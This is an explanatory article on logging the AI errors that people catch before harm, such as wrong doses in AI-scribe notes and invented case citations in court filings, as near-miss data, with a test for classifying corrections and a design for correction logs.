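# Human interception of AI errors as near-miss data

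## Errors that people catch before harm, and why most leave no record

A near-miss is an error that could plausibly have caused harm but did not, either because someone stopped it or by luck. Airlines, railways and hospitals collect reports of near-misses to find weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Artificial intelligence (AI) now drafts medical notes, legal filings, news copy and computer code, and in much of that work a person checks the output before anyone relies on it. These people catch some of the errors, as when a doctor deletes a wrong line or a lawyer strikes out a citation to a case that does not exist. Many such catches are near-misses in the same sense as two aircraft passing too close, and a log of them could show where an AI system fails and how close its errors come to causing harm. Few organizations keep such a log, and a doctor who corrects a note typically signs it and moves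 on to the next patient without reporting the error.

### One note, three endings

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe how one works at their Amsterdam clinic. The doctor asks for consent and starts recording on a phone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the recording, speech recognition turns it into text, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) writes a structured note. The draft appears in the patient's electronic chart 15 to 60 seconds later. The doctor reads it, corrects any errors and signs it, and from then on other people treat it as the doctor's own account.

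Errors in AI-drafted notes vary widely in severity. Meijer and de Jong caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had talked about their cancer history. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Davis, asked physicians to rate each error by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and physicians gave that error the highest rating, for serious and imminent risk.

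Suppose the doctor in that visit had told the patient to take less. The wrong line can end in three ways.

A doctor may notice a wrong dose in an AI draft and put in the right one. This is an *interception*, in which a person notices an AI error and stops it before it causes harm. The edit itself is a *correction*, a person's change to AI-produced text, code or data before anyone uses it. When the AI system recommends or acts instead of drafting, a person can intercept an error through an *override*, a decision not to follow the recommendation or to take over from the system. Many corrections don't intercept an error. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also rewrite drafts to suit the habits of their specialty and to satisfy billing and legal scrutiny.

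The doctor may also sign without noticing the error. The line is then an *escaped error*, one that passed the reviewer and that someone then acted on, sent or published. It may still cause no harm, because the patient remembers what the doctor said and takes the lower dose, or a pharmacist calls to ask about it. The pharmacist is a second *barrier*, meaning any human or technical step that can stop an error before it causes harm. An escaped error can therefore still be a near-miss, so anyone counting near-misses needs rules for borderline cases.

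In the last ending the patient goes on taking the old dose and falls ill.

Outsiders tend to hear only about errors that got at least as far as a patient. An AI scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which led a patient in England to believe they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, took the case from a warning by Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, which found that patients are often the ones who notice such errors. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, retells how Rebecca Green, an Australian who had never taken psychedelic mushrooms, read in her urologist's letter that she was microdosing them. The urologist apologized and corrected the letter but could not determine exactly how the claim had got in. If the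 urologist had deleted the claim before sending the letter, Green would have had no reason to complain and no journalist would have reported the error.

The California pilot gives an idea of how little record remains when people catch errors before harm. Over two months, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with the scribe. They filled in an error survey for 356 of the notes, and in 19 of those they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The only other record was the vendor's figure for the share of words each physician had changed, and technical problems limited the note-by-note version to 960 notes. That percentage doesn't show whether a physician deleted a metformin instruction or tidied a sentence. A proper *correction log* or *override log* stores what the AI system produced and what the person did with it.

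### Where near-miss reporting came from

The practice of studying near misses grew out of factory safety. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) traces it to H. W. Heinrich, who had worked for 17 years, mainly in insurance, when he published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich thought employers were wrong to investigate major injuries and ignore mishaps that happened to hurt nobody, so he widened the word "accident" to include them. From insurance claims he estimated that of every 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and 1 disables somebody. Safety managers have drawn this as a triangle or an iceberg ever since. The idea appeals because a factory that studies all of these accidents can learn from 330 events instead of only the disabling one.

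Aviation later built voluntary, confidential reporting on the same idea. The Scottish train operator ScotRail piloted a confidential scheme for railway staff in 1996. Hospitals then adopted similar systems. The anesthesia department at the University of California, San Francisco, ran its own near-miss system, and *An analysis of near misses identified by anesthesia providers* sorted three years of its reports by cause, such as equipment, human error or a poor culture of safety. Definitions of a near miss vary slightly. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* counts events that staff intercepted before *permanent* injury, so it includes a patient whose breathing temporarily worsened. The stricter definition given above would exclude that case because the patient came to some harm.

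Wright cites the Dutch researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf, who gave three purposes for which organizations use near-miss reports: to see how small failures grow into near-misses, to count which factors keep recurring, and to keep people alert when real accidents have become rare. For all three, the account of what went wrong matters more than the number of near-misses.

### Do near-misses and accidents share causes?

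All this assumes that near-misses and accidents have the same causes, which safety researchers call the common cause hypothesis. If it is false, a hospital could study caught errors for years without preventing any serious accidents. Heinrich's own evidence for it was thin. He assigned one cause to each of 50,000 accidents, apparently alone and with no one checking his coding, and found much the same mix of causes whether the accidents led to major injuries, minor injuries or none.

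Critics have gone after the ratio first. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and got 1 serious injury to 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. A German series suggested 70,000 near-accidents for each death. The figures differ by trade and nobody has shown that they stay put from year to year, so cutting the bottom of the triangle need not shrink the top. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, went through 17 years of data and found no discernible association between a company's rate of recordable injuries and its deaths. (Recordable injuries are not near-misses, but they sit below deaths in the same triangle.)

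The more damaging criticism is that minor and severe injuries often have different causes. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, written with two co-authors, rejected the hypothesis, noting that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. The safety researcher Andrew Hale studied a Dutch chemical plant where nearly all the injuries that led to lost working time came from activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. Records of those injuries would not help anyone foresee a leaking tank.

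Wright replies that a ratio shows how often events happen but not what causes them. For example, a train that passes a red signal causes no harm if the track layout keeps other trains out of its path, but the same lapse by the driver can end in a collision elsewhere. The two places would produce very different triangles from the same cause. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires comparing causes directly, which Wright did for 240 incidents at one British rail company. She coded 750 causal factors of 21 types and compared their frequency across near-misses, incidents with damage, and incidents with injuries or deaths. Only three types differed significantly: knowledge-based errors, training and procedures.

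Wright called this qualified support, which seems about right, since a real difference could easily go undetected with 240 incidents spread over 21 factors. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found matching patterns of causes on Dutch railways, though the two rail studies share an author. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) also reported support, from just sixteen French reports of serious near-misses. They added that the factors may still influence one another differently in near-misses and accidents.

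Hale's narrower version of the hypothesis holds up better than Heinrich's. He suggested that only near-misses that could have turned serious are likely to share causes with serious accidents. That excludes the stair falls. For AI-drafted notes, it would include the metformin line but not the clumsy phrasing. The difficulty is that someone has to judge what could have happened. When the British rail scheme asked reporters to do so, they rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal, perhaps because they wanted to be taken seriously or pictured the worst case.

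AI output gives a further reason to expect caught and escaped errors to share causes, and a further reason to doubt it. The scribe drops a word before any doctor reads the draft, so the cause of that mistake is the same whether or not the doctor notices it. But an escaped error also has a second cause, the reviewer's failure to notice it, and some errors are harder to notice than others. The Amsterdam scribe once rendered the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which hardly anyone would sign, whereas a test result without its "null" reads normally. A log of catches will therefore contain more obvious errors like the first than missing negatives, and is better evidence about what the software gets wrong than about what reviewers let through.

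### Why public incident databases miss the catches

Two large public collections of AI failures might include near-misses. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so its definition includes them. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines *incidents* as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and keeps a separate class of *hazards*. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals as of spring 2026: 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

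Most of the hazards should not count as near-misses, though they look similar. The OECD defines a hazard as an event, a circumstance or a series of events involving AI that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Because a circumstance is enough, a news story reporting that AI scribes confuse similar drug names describes a hazard even if it identifies no patient or note. A near-miss requires an actual error in a particular case that someone stopped or that luck made harmless. Some near-misses would also fit the OECD's definition if reports of them reached the monitor. But Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor's filters also let in trend stories and accounts of possible vulnerabilities, so the figure of 5,312 can't be read as a count of near-misses.

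Both collections depend on what someone has already made public. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news feed. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that, as of May 2024, four named people had supplied about half of the database's incidents and the leading sources were American and British news outlets.

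Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter such a database. Harm must occur and be detectable, someone must recognize it as an AI failure, and a record must be created and survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. An intercepted error fails the first filter because no harm occurs. Even if that filter required only an error, most interceptions would fail the third, which requires a record, because the doctor who sees the wrong line and knows where it came from deletes it. The chemotherapy line from Amsterdam is public because two cardiologists happened to write an article about their scribe.

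Regulation does little to get near-misses recorded. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). They found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI, although such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries. In 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties proposed that AI developers and deployers share near-misses, as aviation does, because catalogues of media reports pick up events too late. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) asks organizations to set up reporting channels that take little effort to use, and routines for changing tests and interfaces in response to the reports.

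In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a structured review for hospitals of individual AI errors and near-misses, named after the meetings where doctors go over deaths and complications. Such a review has to preserve the facts of each case, and with a scribe there is little time to do this. After a week, the Amsterdam clinic's system deletes the audio that someone could use to check the draft.

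## Deciding which overrides and corrections count as near-misses

Software that compares an AI draft with the signed note records one edit whether the doctor corrected a dose or changed "commenced" to "started". Anyone who wants to use such a log as near-miss data needs a rule that distinguishes error corrections from wording changes, including in less obvious cases.

Published definitions of a near-miss don't go that far, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that their own may not be usable as it stands. A stricter test has four parts, and an override or correction has to meet all of them:

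1. The AI output was wrong by a standard that someone had stated in advance.
2. Someone would have used the output if the person had not acted.
3. Using it could plausibly have caused harm.
4. The person stopped it before any harm occurred.

Near-misses that come about by luck alone leave no override or correction to classify.

### The test applied to one prescription

Mui and colleagues illustrate their review method for hospitals with a refill of methotrexate, a drug that arthritis patients take once a week and that can kill them if taken daily. The patient's medication history is incomplete, a pill bottle from elsewhere indicates a daily dose, and the AI system recommends that dose. The doctor who reads the recommendation might change it to weekly.

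The standard here is the prescribing guidance for the drug, which predates the AI system's output. Without a standard stated in advance, the only evidence that the text was wrong would be that the doctor changed it. Mui and colleagues propose a form on which clinicians record the "expected safe output" and the guideline or study behind that judgment. Clinicians fill it in after the event, so hindsight could affect their answer. Lawyers have a clearer standard. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the High Court in London held in 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments.

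If the doctor's signature sends the refill to the pharmacy, the daily dose would have been used. "Used" here means that the output would have moved on to the next step as if it were right, even if a pharmacist was going to look at it there.

Harm is plausible if the person classifying the entry can explain in a sentence or two how the output would lead to injury, without assuming a second unlikely mistake. This case meets that condition because the patient would only have to follow the label on the bottle to take seven times the intended amount. Finally, the doctor changed the dose before the patient took any tablets. If the patient had already fallen ill, the correction would have limited the harm, and the case would count as an accident.

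It is unknown how consistently busy staff would classify such cases. Two clinicians sorted five of these examples by trigger, mechanism, effect on care and remedy, and agreed on all 20 classifications. But both had co-written the paper, and the examples were short illustrations with the error already pointed out.

### Style changes, rough drafts and lucky catches

Style edits usually don't count as near-misses because the original wording would have caused no harm. An example is correcting an AI draft that breaks a newspaper's written rule to spell out numbers below ten. Whether an edit counts depends on how it changes the meaning, and even a small edit can change it a lot. Adding "alleged" to a crime story, for instance, may prevent a libel claim.

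An error in a draft that nobody was going to use is not a near-miss. If a reporter asks a chatbot for ten headlines to get started and then writes an eleventh, a false headline among the ten was never close to print. But people also say "it's only a starting point" about drafts that they mostly send out untouched, so past behavior is a better guide than stated intentions. If a team sends out a good share of such drafts with little change, it should assume that it would have used this one too.

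People catch some errors partly by luck. A doctor might skim a draft note, see nothing wrong, and spot the error only when the patient phones about something else and the doctor reopens the note. This counts as a near-miss because a person stopped the error in time. The log should still record how the doctor noticed it, because the next patient may not phone. Mui and colleagues include how an error came to light in the minimum facts to collect.

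An error that gets past several reviewers before someone stops it counts as one near-miss. It is also an escaped error for each reviewer who missed it. The record should list those reviewers in the order they checked the work, since this shows where the checking is weak.

### When the person is wrong and the AI is right

Overriding a correct recommendation is not a near-miss, because the person has not caught an error. Such overrides may make up much of a log. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic American city from October 2016 to March 2020. A risk tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the chance of missing court and, separately, on the chance of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. Across 37,855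 cases, the 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Those percentages don't show whether the judge or the tool was right. A judge may override the tool simply because they want to jail fewer people than its designers do. And when a judge detains someone the tool would have released, that person cannot miss court or commit a new offense outside, so nobody learns whether the override prevented either.

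Angelova and colleagues dealt with differences in leniency by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For judge $j$ they calculated

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest. $M_{s(j)}$ is the share who would have done so if the tool had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge picked worse than the tool.

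The missing outcomes of jailed defendants were harder to handle. Defendants who came in at the same time and place got their judge more or less at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone below that score, to estimate how all those defendants would have behaved if released.

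About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool (standard error 6 percentage points). An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though that figure is less certain (standard error 14 points). On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. The remaining 10% beat the tool, apparently by using information it lacked well. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race. How often a judge overrode the tool did not predict which group they fell into.

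The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge who does badly overall will still get some overrides right. The study covers one city, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. Still, the study is strong evidence against counting all of the roughly 6,800 overrides in these cases as caught errors. It also shows how little we can learn from an override log alone. When Angelova and colleagues tried the calculation without using the near-random assignment of judges, the share who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

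Risk scores also need a different standard from prescriptions. A missed court date doesn't prove a low score wrong, because even a 10% risk comes true one time in ten. In a single case, only the information behind the score can be wrong, for example if it includes a conviction that belongs to another person with the same name. A judge who notices that and overrides the recommendation has caught an error. If the judge overrides it because of a bad feeling about the defendant, the log can't show whether the judge was right.

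### Two court cases that did not exist

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, also represents foreign authorities that seek extradition. In 2025 it opposed the appeals of two Romanians, Andreea-Maria Tobosaru and Ionut-Andrei Tofan. English law allows extradition of a convicted person only for a sentence of at least four months, and the two argued that courts should look at the sentence for each offense separately. An older ruling, *Pilecki*, went against their argument. To show that judges still followed it, the CPS cited *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, neither of which exists. The CPS later accepted that AI had probably produced them.

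Mr Justice Sweeting (2026), in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, dismissed both appeals on July 8, 2026 and set out the episode in a postscript. The false citations met these checks on their way to the hearing of February 10:

| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By June 3, 2025 | A CPS lawyer reviews the document before filing | Lawyer does not check the citations properly |
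| June 12, 2025 | A junior barrister for the CPS side prepares a second document | Both citations carry over |
| September 18, 2025 | A judge reads the papers and gives permission to appeal | Nobody notices |
| By February 2, 2026 | A junior barrister for the CPS side looks for the cases | Cannot find them and tells the CPS |
| February 3–5, 2026 | The Romanians' lawyers search legal databases | Cannot find them; the CPS and then the court hear of it |

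The episode passes the test, though only narrowly in one respect. The citations were plainly wrong, and false precedents could plausibly mislead a judge deciding whether to send two people to prison abroad. The error came to light before the hearing and, according to Sweeting, did not affect the argument or the judgment. It is less clear that anyone would still have used the citations by then, because the CPS side's main written argument, dated February 2, no longer relied on them. But it did not withdraw them, and the two earlier documents were still before the court, so a judge could have found the cases there and relied on them.

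Lawyers on both sides caught the error by trying to look the cases up, but the CPS at first reported only one of the catches. Its March 3 letter to the court gave the impression that nobody on its own side had noticed until the Romanians' lawyers wrote. Sweeting repeated this in the draft judgment, and the CPS did not correct it until June 9. The barrister on the CPS side had noticed first, so besides better checking, the CPS needs a way to tell the court about such a discovery without waiting for the other side.

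The CPS called the reviewing lawyer's failure to check the document the critical failing, so the first check was a suitable barrier that did not work. A personal comment piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, argues that the earlier stages were not designed to catch this kind of error and that someone happened to question material they could not verify. The claim about design is fair for the permission stage, where the judge's task was to decide whether the appeals deserved a hearing, but not for the first check.

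After the discovery, senior managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. The CPS described the error as isolated and concluded that the risk of another was low. The review supported only the narrower conclusion that this lawyer had not been filing false citations routinely. Assuming the managers would have recognized a false citation, finding none in 78 cases is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a problem in up to about 4% of the lawyer's cases. The review could not show what other lawyers were doing with the same tools. It also could not show how many invented authorities this lawyer had deleted before filing, because it covered only finished cases. A correction log would record those deletions as near-misses.

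Seven weeks after the CPS sent its letter, another of its prosecutors relied on a nonexistent case in deciding to continue prosecuting a boy for an alleged offense at the age of 11. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the written record referred three times to a 2024 authority called *R v J*. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the prosecutor took the decision on April 21, a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed it six days later, and the boy's lawyers found the error only after the CPS disclosed the record in October. The attribution to AI comes from the *Guardian*'s reporting, not from the court. This incident fails the four-part test because the prosecutor acted on the citation before anyone noticed the error. The High Court found that the error made no difference to the outcome,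 since none of the legal principles attached to the invented case was wrong.

The Tobosaru case is public because Sweeting chose to write it up, which Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* called an "unusual step". It is now incident 1603 in the AI Incident Database, based on one press report.

### Is a catch just the system working?

Suppose the CPS lawyer had looked up the two cases before filing and deleted them. A serious objection to counting that deletion as a near-miss is that the process worked as intended, because the CPS has a lawyer review documents to remove mistakes. On this view, a near-miss requires the process to have failed, and an error in a first draft is no more a near-miss than a typo is.

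The objection has some force. If all the doctors' notes in the California scribe pilot had potentially serious errors at the same rate as the notes they surveyed, 31 doctors would have caught about 400 such errors in two months. No hospital could investigate them all, and staff would soon stop treating the word "near-miss" as a warning.

Long before AI, hospitals had to decide which changes to prescriptions counted as near-misses. Pharmacists regularly stop wrong doses, and the index that many American hospitals use to grade medication errors puts these in category B, for errors that occurred but did not reach the patient. The hospital records the doctor's error even though catching it is a routine part of the pharmacist's work. If a pharmacist suggests a cheaper brand and the doctor agrees, the prescription also changes, but the pharmacist has not found an error.

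Oil refineries and chemical plants go further and count how often they need their safety systems. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. That is exactly what the valve is for, yet the American Petroleum Institute's guide to safety indicators, RP 754, counts such an event as a demand on a safety system. It ranks these demands one tier below actual leaks and leaves out routine tests. Engineers want the count because no valve works every time:

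$$\text{expected failures} = \text{demands} \times \text{chance that the barrier fails on a demand}$$

A valve that has to open ten times a year and sticks once in a hundred attempts will fail about once in ten years. If the number of demands doubles, so does the expected number of failures, even though the valve is as good as before. The same arithmetic applies to people who review AI output. If 400 serious errors reach a group of doctors and they catch 95%, 20 get through. If a new version of the software doubles the errors to 800 and the doctors still catch 95%, 40 get through, even though every extra catch is normal operation.

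So the objection doesn't justify discarding routine catches. The comparison is weak in one respect, though, because a pressure gauge can record the demand whether or not the valve opens, while a correction log gets an entry only when the reviewer notices the error. A rising count may therefore mean worse software or more careful reviewers. The objection is also right that a doctor's ordinary edit and a catch by opposing lawyers months after filing should be counted separately.

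### Two levels of near-miss

The answer is to sort the entries that pass the four-part test by what still stood between the error and harm.

- A *routine correction* is a catch with at least one more planned check still to come that looks for the same kind of error. The organization counts these and watches the trend, but it need not investigate each one.
- A *last-barrier catch* is a catch with no such check left. Someone should preserve the evidence and find out why every earlier check failed, or why there was none.

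A later check counts only if it is planned and covers the kind of error in question. A copy editor who reads only for spelling is not a barrier against a wrong dose in a health article, and a patient who might remember what the doctor said is not a planned check. If somebody outside the organization finds the error, it is always a last-barrier catch, because every check the organization controlled had already failed. Tobosaru belongs in this category. The methotrexate correction is routine if a pharmacist later checks how often the patient should take the drug; otherwise, it is a last-barrier catch.

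The rule is awkward to apply to AI scribes. The doctor's reading is often the only planned check on a note, so every potentially harmful error the doctor catches is a last-barrier catch, and there may be hundreds. A clinic can reasonably investigate those with the worst potential harm and a random sample of the rest. It should not relabel them as routine to save work, because that would hide the fact that no further check was planned after the doctor's.

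## Recording the AI output, the human change and the reason

To classify the methotrexate correction, someone has to know that the AI draft read "daily", that the doctor changed it to "weekly", and whether a pharmacist would have checked the frequency afterwards. The signed prescription shows only "weekly", so the rest has to come from a record that a person or software made at the time.

The intake form that Mui and colleagues propose for hospitals is a good model. A clinician fills in twelve fields, including the AI tool, the input, the output, the expected safe output and the potential harm. Investigators can add technical details later, such as the model version and whether logs exist. But the form is meant for reviewing single incidents and needs additions to work as a correction log. It has no row for what the clinician did, although Mui and colleagues call for one in the accompanying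 text, and none for the final wording or the reason for the change.

| Field | Place in the form | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Clinician's part | Whether the AI system misread good information or repeated bad information |
| Original output | Clinician's part | The evidence that there was an error at all |
| Model, version and settings | Tool name in the clinician's part, the rest in the investigator's | Whether an update caused the error or fixed it |
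| What the user saw | No row; the text lists "interface context" as evidence to keep | Whether the reviewer ignored a warning or never got one |
| Final version or action | No row | Whether the person corrected the output, abandoned it or used it as it was |
| Time | Investigator's part, as timestamps | The order of the checks and how long the error stood |
| Reason | No row | Whether the change fixed a fact or suited a preference |
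| Possible harm | Clinician's part | Any way to put a wrong dose ahead of a typo |
| How someone noticed | Only the source of the report | Whether a planned check worked or somebody got lucky |
| Later planned checks | No row | Whether this was a routine correction or a last-barrier catch |

The AI system's settings, including its standing instructions, are easy to leave out of the record. Mui and colleagues used the same standing instructions for all their example cases, and these told the AI system to name any missing information that a recommendation depended on. In the methotrexate case, the outside records gave no schedule, and the AI system didn't mention this. A reviewer who saw only the output might suggest adding such an instruction, without knowing that it was already there and had failed. Mui and colleagues instead suggest, among other measures, a fixed software rule that checks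 the frequency of every methotrexate prescription.

### One completed record

The record below uses their methotrexate example, an invented case with output from the model Claude Opus 4.7. Rows marked with an asterisk contain further invented details to show what the missing fields would hold.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Woman of 54 with rheumatoid arthritis, new to the practice. Outside records: methotrexate 10 mg, no schedule. Pill bottle: 10 mg daily. |
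| Original output | Refill methotrexate 10 mg daily with folic acid; routine monitoring; blood tests in six weeks |
| Model and settings | Claude Opus 4.7, with standing instructions for a clinical assistant |
| What the user saw* | The recommendation, with no warning; the outside records were on another screen |
| Final action* | Doctor prescribes 10 mg once a week after phoning the previous clinic |
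| Time* | Output 10:42, change 10:51, signature 10:52 |
| Reason* | AI output wrong: it repeated an unsafe frequency from the bottle |
| Possible harm | Severe methotrexate poisoning, possibly fatal |
| How someone noticed* | Doctor read the frequency before signing |
| Later planned checks* | Pharmacist checks the frequency, so this is a routine correction |

Software can fill in the input, the output, the settings, the screen contents, the final version and the times, and the organization knows its own later checks. The doctor then only has to record the reason, the possible harm and how the error came to light. Mui and colleagues expect near-misses to reach review more often when clinicians recognize that AI played a part, but software can store the draft and the final text even when they don't.

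### How software finds the change

Once both texts are stored, a program can line them up and mark the differences. A common method is the algorithm Eugene Myers published in 1986, which the version-control program Git uses by default to compare code line by line. For prose, it makes more sense to compare word by word.

Picture a grid with the words of the draft along the top and the words of the final text down the side. The program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. A step to the right deletes a word of the draft, and a step down inserts a word of the final text. Where the two words match, the program can move diagonally, which keeps the word and costs nothing. It works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, until it reaches the far corner. The result is the smallest number of deletions and insertions that turns one text into the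 other:

$$D = N + M - 2L$$

Here $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of words in the draft and the final text, and $L$ is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. Replacing one word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

Suppose the doctor changes two lines of a note:

| AI draft | Final text | $N$ | $M$ | $L$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill methotrexate 10 mg daily | Refill methotrexate 10 mg weekly | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
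| She tells me that her joints feel fine at the moment | Patient currently reports no joint symptoms | 11 | 6 | 0 | 17 |

The first change prevents a sevenfold overdose and counts as 2 edits, while the second counts as 17 without changing the meaning. Rewriting a whole paragraph in the same way could easily count as a hundred or more. A log that ranks changes by size would therefore rank the dose correction last.

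Small choices in how the software compares texts can also hide a dangerous change. Many programs strip out punctuation before they compare words, so that a new comma doesn't count as an edit. If the program removes the decimal point too, "1.0 mg" and "10 mg" become identical, and the program misses a tenfold change in dose. Moving text, by contrast, inflates the edit count. If a doctor moves the last sentence of a note to the beginning, the program counts every word of it as deleted in one place and inserted in another, though no words have changed. An organization should therefore keep the full text of both versions and not rely on the stored edit count, since it can recalculate the count later with a better method.

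No comparison can recover why the doctor made the change.

### Asking for the reason

The easiest way to find out why someone overrode a recommendation is to show them a menu when they do it. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined how this worked in two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The software there used fixed rules, not AI, to warn doctors about risky prescriptions, but getting busy people to explain an override is the same problem. Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts, or 95%, and each time they had to choose an entry from a menu.

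Doctors chose "No Overridden Reason Selected", which was itself a menu option, for 37.7% of the overrides. For another 43.4%, they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. About four in five overrides therefore had no recorded reason. This was partly a problem with the menu, because most of the other options named who had reviewed the alert (for instance, "Pharmacist Reviewed Allergy"), and none gave a clinical reason, such as the patient having taken the drug safely before.

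The free-text comment box that followed the menu was even less useful. Doctors filled it in for 13,461 overrides, fewer than 1 in 300, and 68% of these comments were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the rest were informative, like one about a patient who was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, but others amounted to "allowed by doctor".

The number of alerts probably explains much of this. Hospital inpatients' prescriptions set off 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Across both hospitals, four-fifths of alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up 9 mg of the blood thinner warfarin could trigger several at once. To find out whether overrides were justified, the researchers had to go back to the patients' records. Two pharmacists did so for 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate,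 but only 16 of the 37 that concerned newly recorded drug allergies. (They took similar numbers from most types of alert, so the 79% doesn't describe overrides as a whole.)

A short menu of clinical reasons can produce better answers. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a rule-based alert in a trial across 15 American primary care clinics. The alert recommended treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and had to choose one of four reasons or "other". They most often chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", so a reviewer at least knows to look for a repeat measurement in the patient's record.

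The doctors also typed 98 comments, some of which contain the kind of detail a near-miss log needs. "Does not have CKD" suggests that the software had the diagnosis wrong. Others mentioned past allergic reactions to the recommended type of drug, but one comment was just "x". The improvement can't be credited to the menu alone, since the trial produced about a thousand alerts in a year and the Riyadh hospitals produced millions. Even so, for 182 alerts the doctors chose "remind me next visit", the only way to close an alert without accepting it or giving a reason. Samal and colleagues suggest that this may have been a workaround.

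Compulsory questions can themselves cause harm. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to deal with it before continuing the visit. One doctor asked in capital letters for it to be removed. In four cases doctors apparently signed a drug order by mistake, and one patient later found a blood pressure drug on their list that they had never taken. Samal and colleagues cite earlier research linking such errors to alerts that block a doctor's work.

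Interviewing the doctor later avoids interrupting a visit, and the interviewer can ask what made the doctor recheck the draft. The interview would fit into the investigator's stage of the framework that Mui and colleagues describe, though they have not yet tested the framework in routine care. The weakness of this method is that it relies on memory. The doctors in the California pilot averaged 243 notes each in two months, and few people could remember one changed word among so many. The interviewer would need to come within days and bring both versions of the text. Even then, a doctor who now knows that the draft was dangerous may remember being more suspicious of it than they were.

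Rough estimates of the time doctors spend answering can help in deciding how often to ask. If each menu choice took five seconds, the Riyadh doctors spent about 5,900 hours on theirs, four-fifths of it on entries without a reason. In the California pilot, a ten-second question after every note would have taken each doctor about 40 minutes over the two months. If potentially serious errors were as common there as in the surveyed notes, each doctor would have met only about 13, and a ten-second question about each would have taken roughly two minutes in total.

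Software can't pick out exactly those 13, but it could prompt for a reason only when someone changes a number, a drug name or a word such as "no", which would still spare doctors most of the questions. The menu could offer "AI output wrong", "AI output incomplete", "my preference" and "no time to answer". The last option is useful because a missing reason is easier to interpret than one that someone picked just to close the window. Interviews are expensive, so they are best reserved for cases that the organization investigates anyway.

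### What the EU AI Act requires

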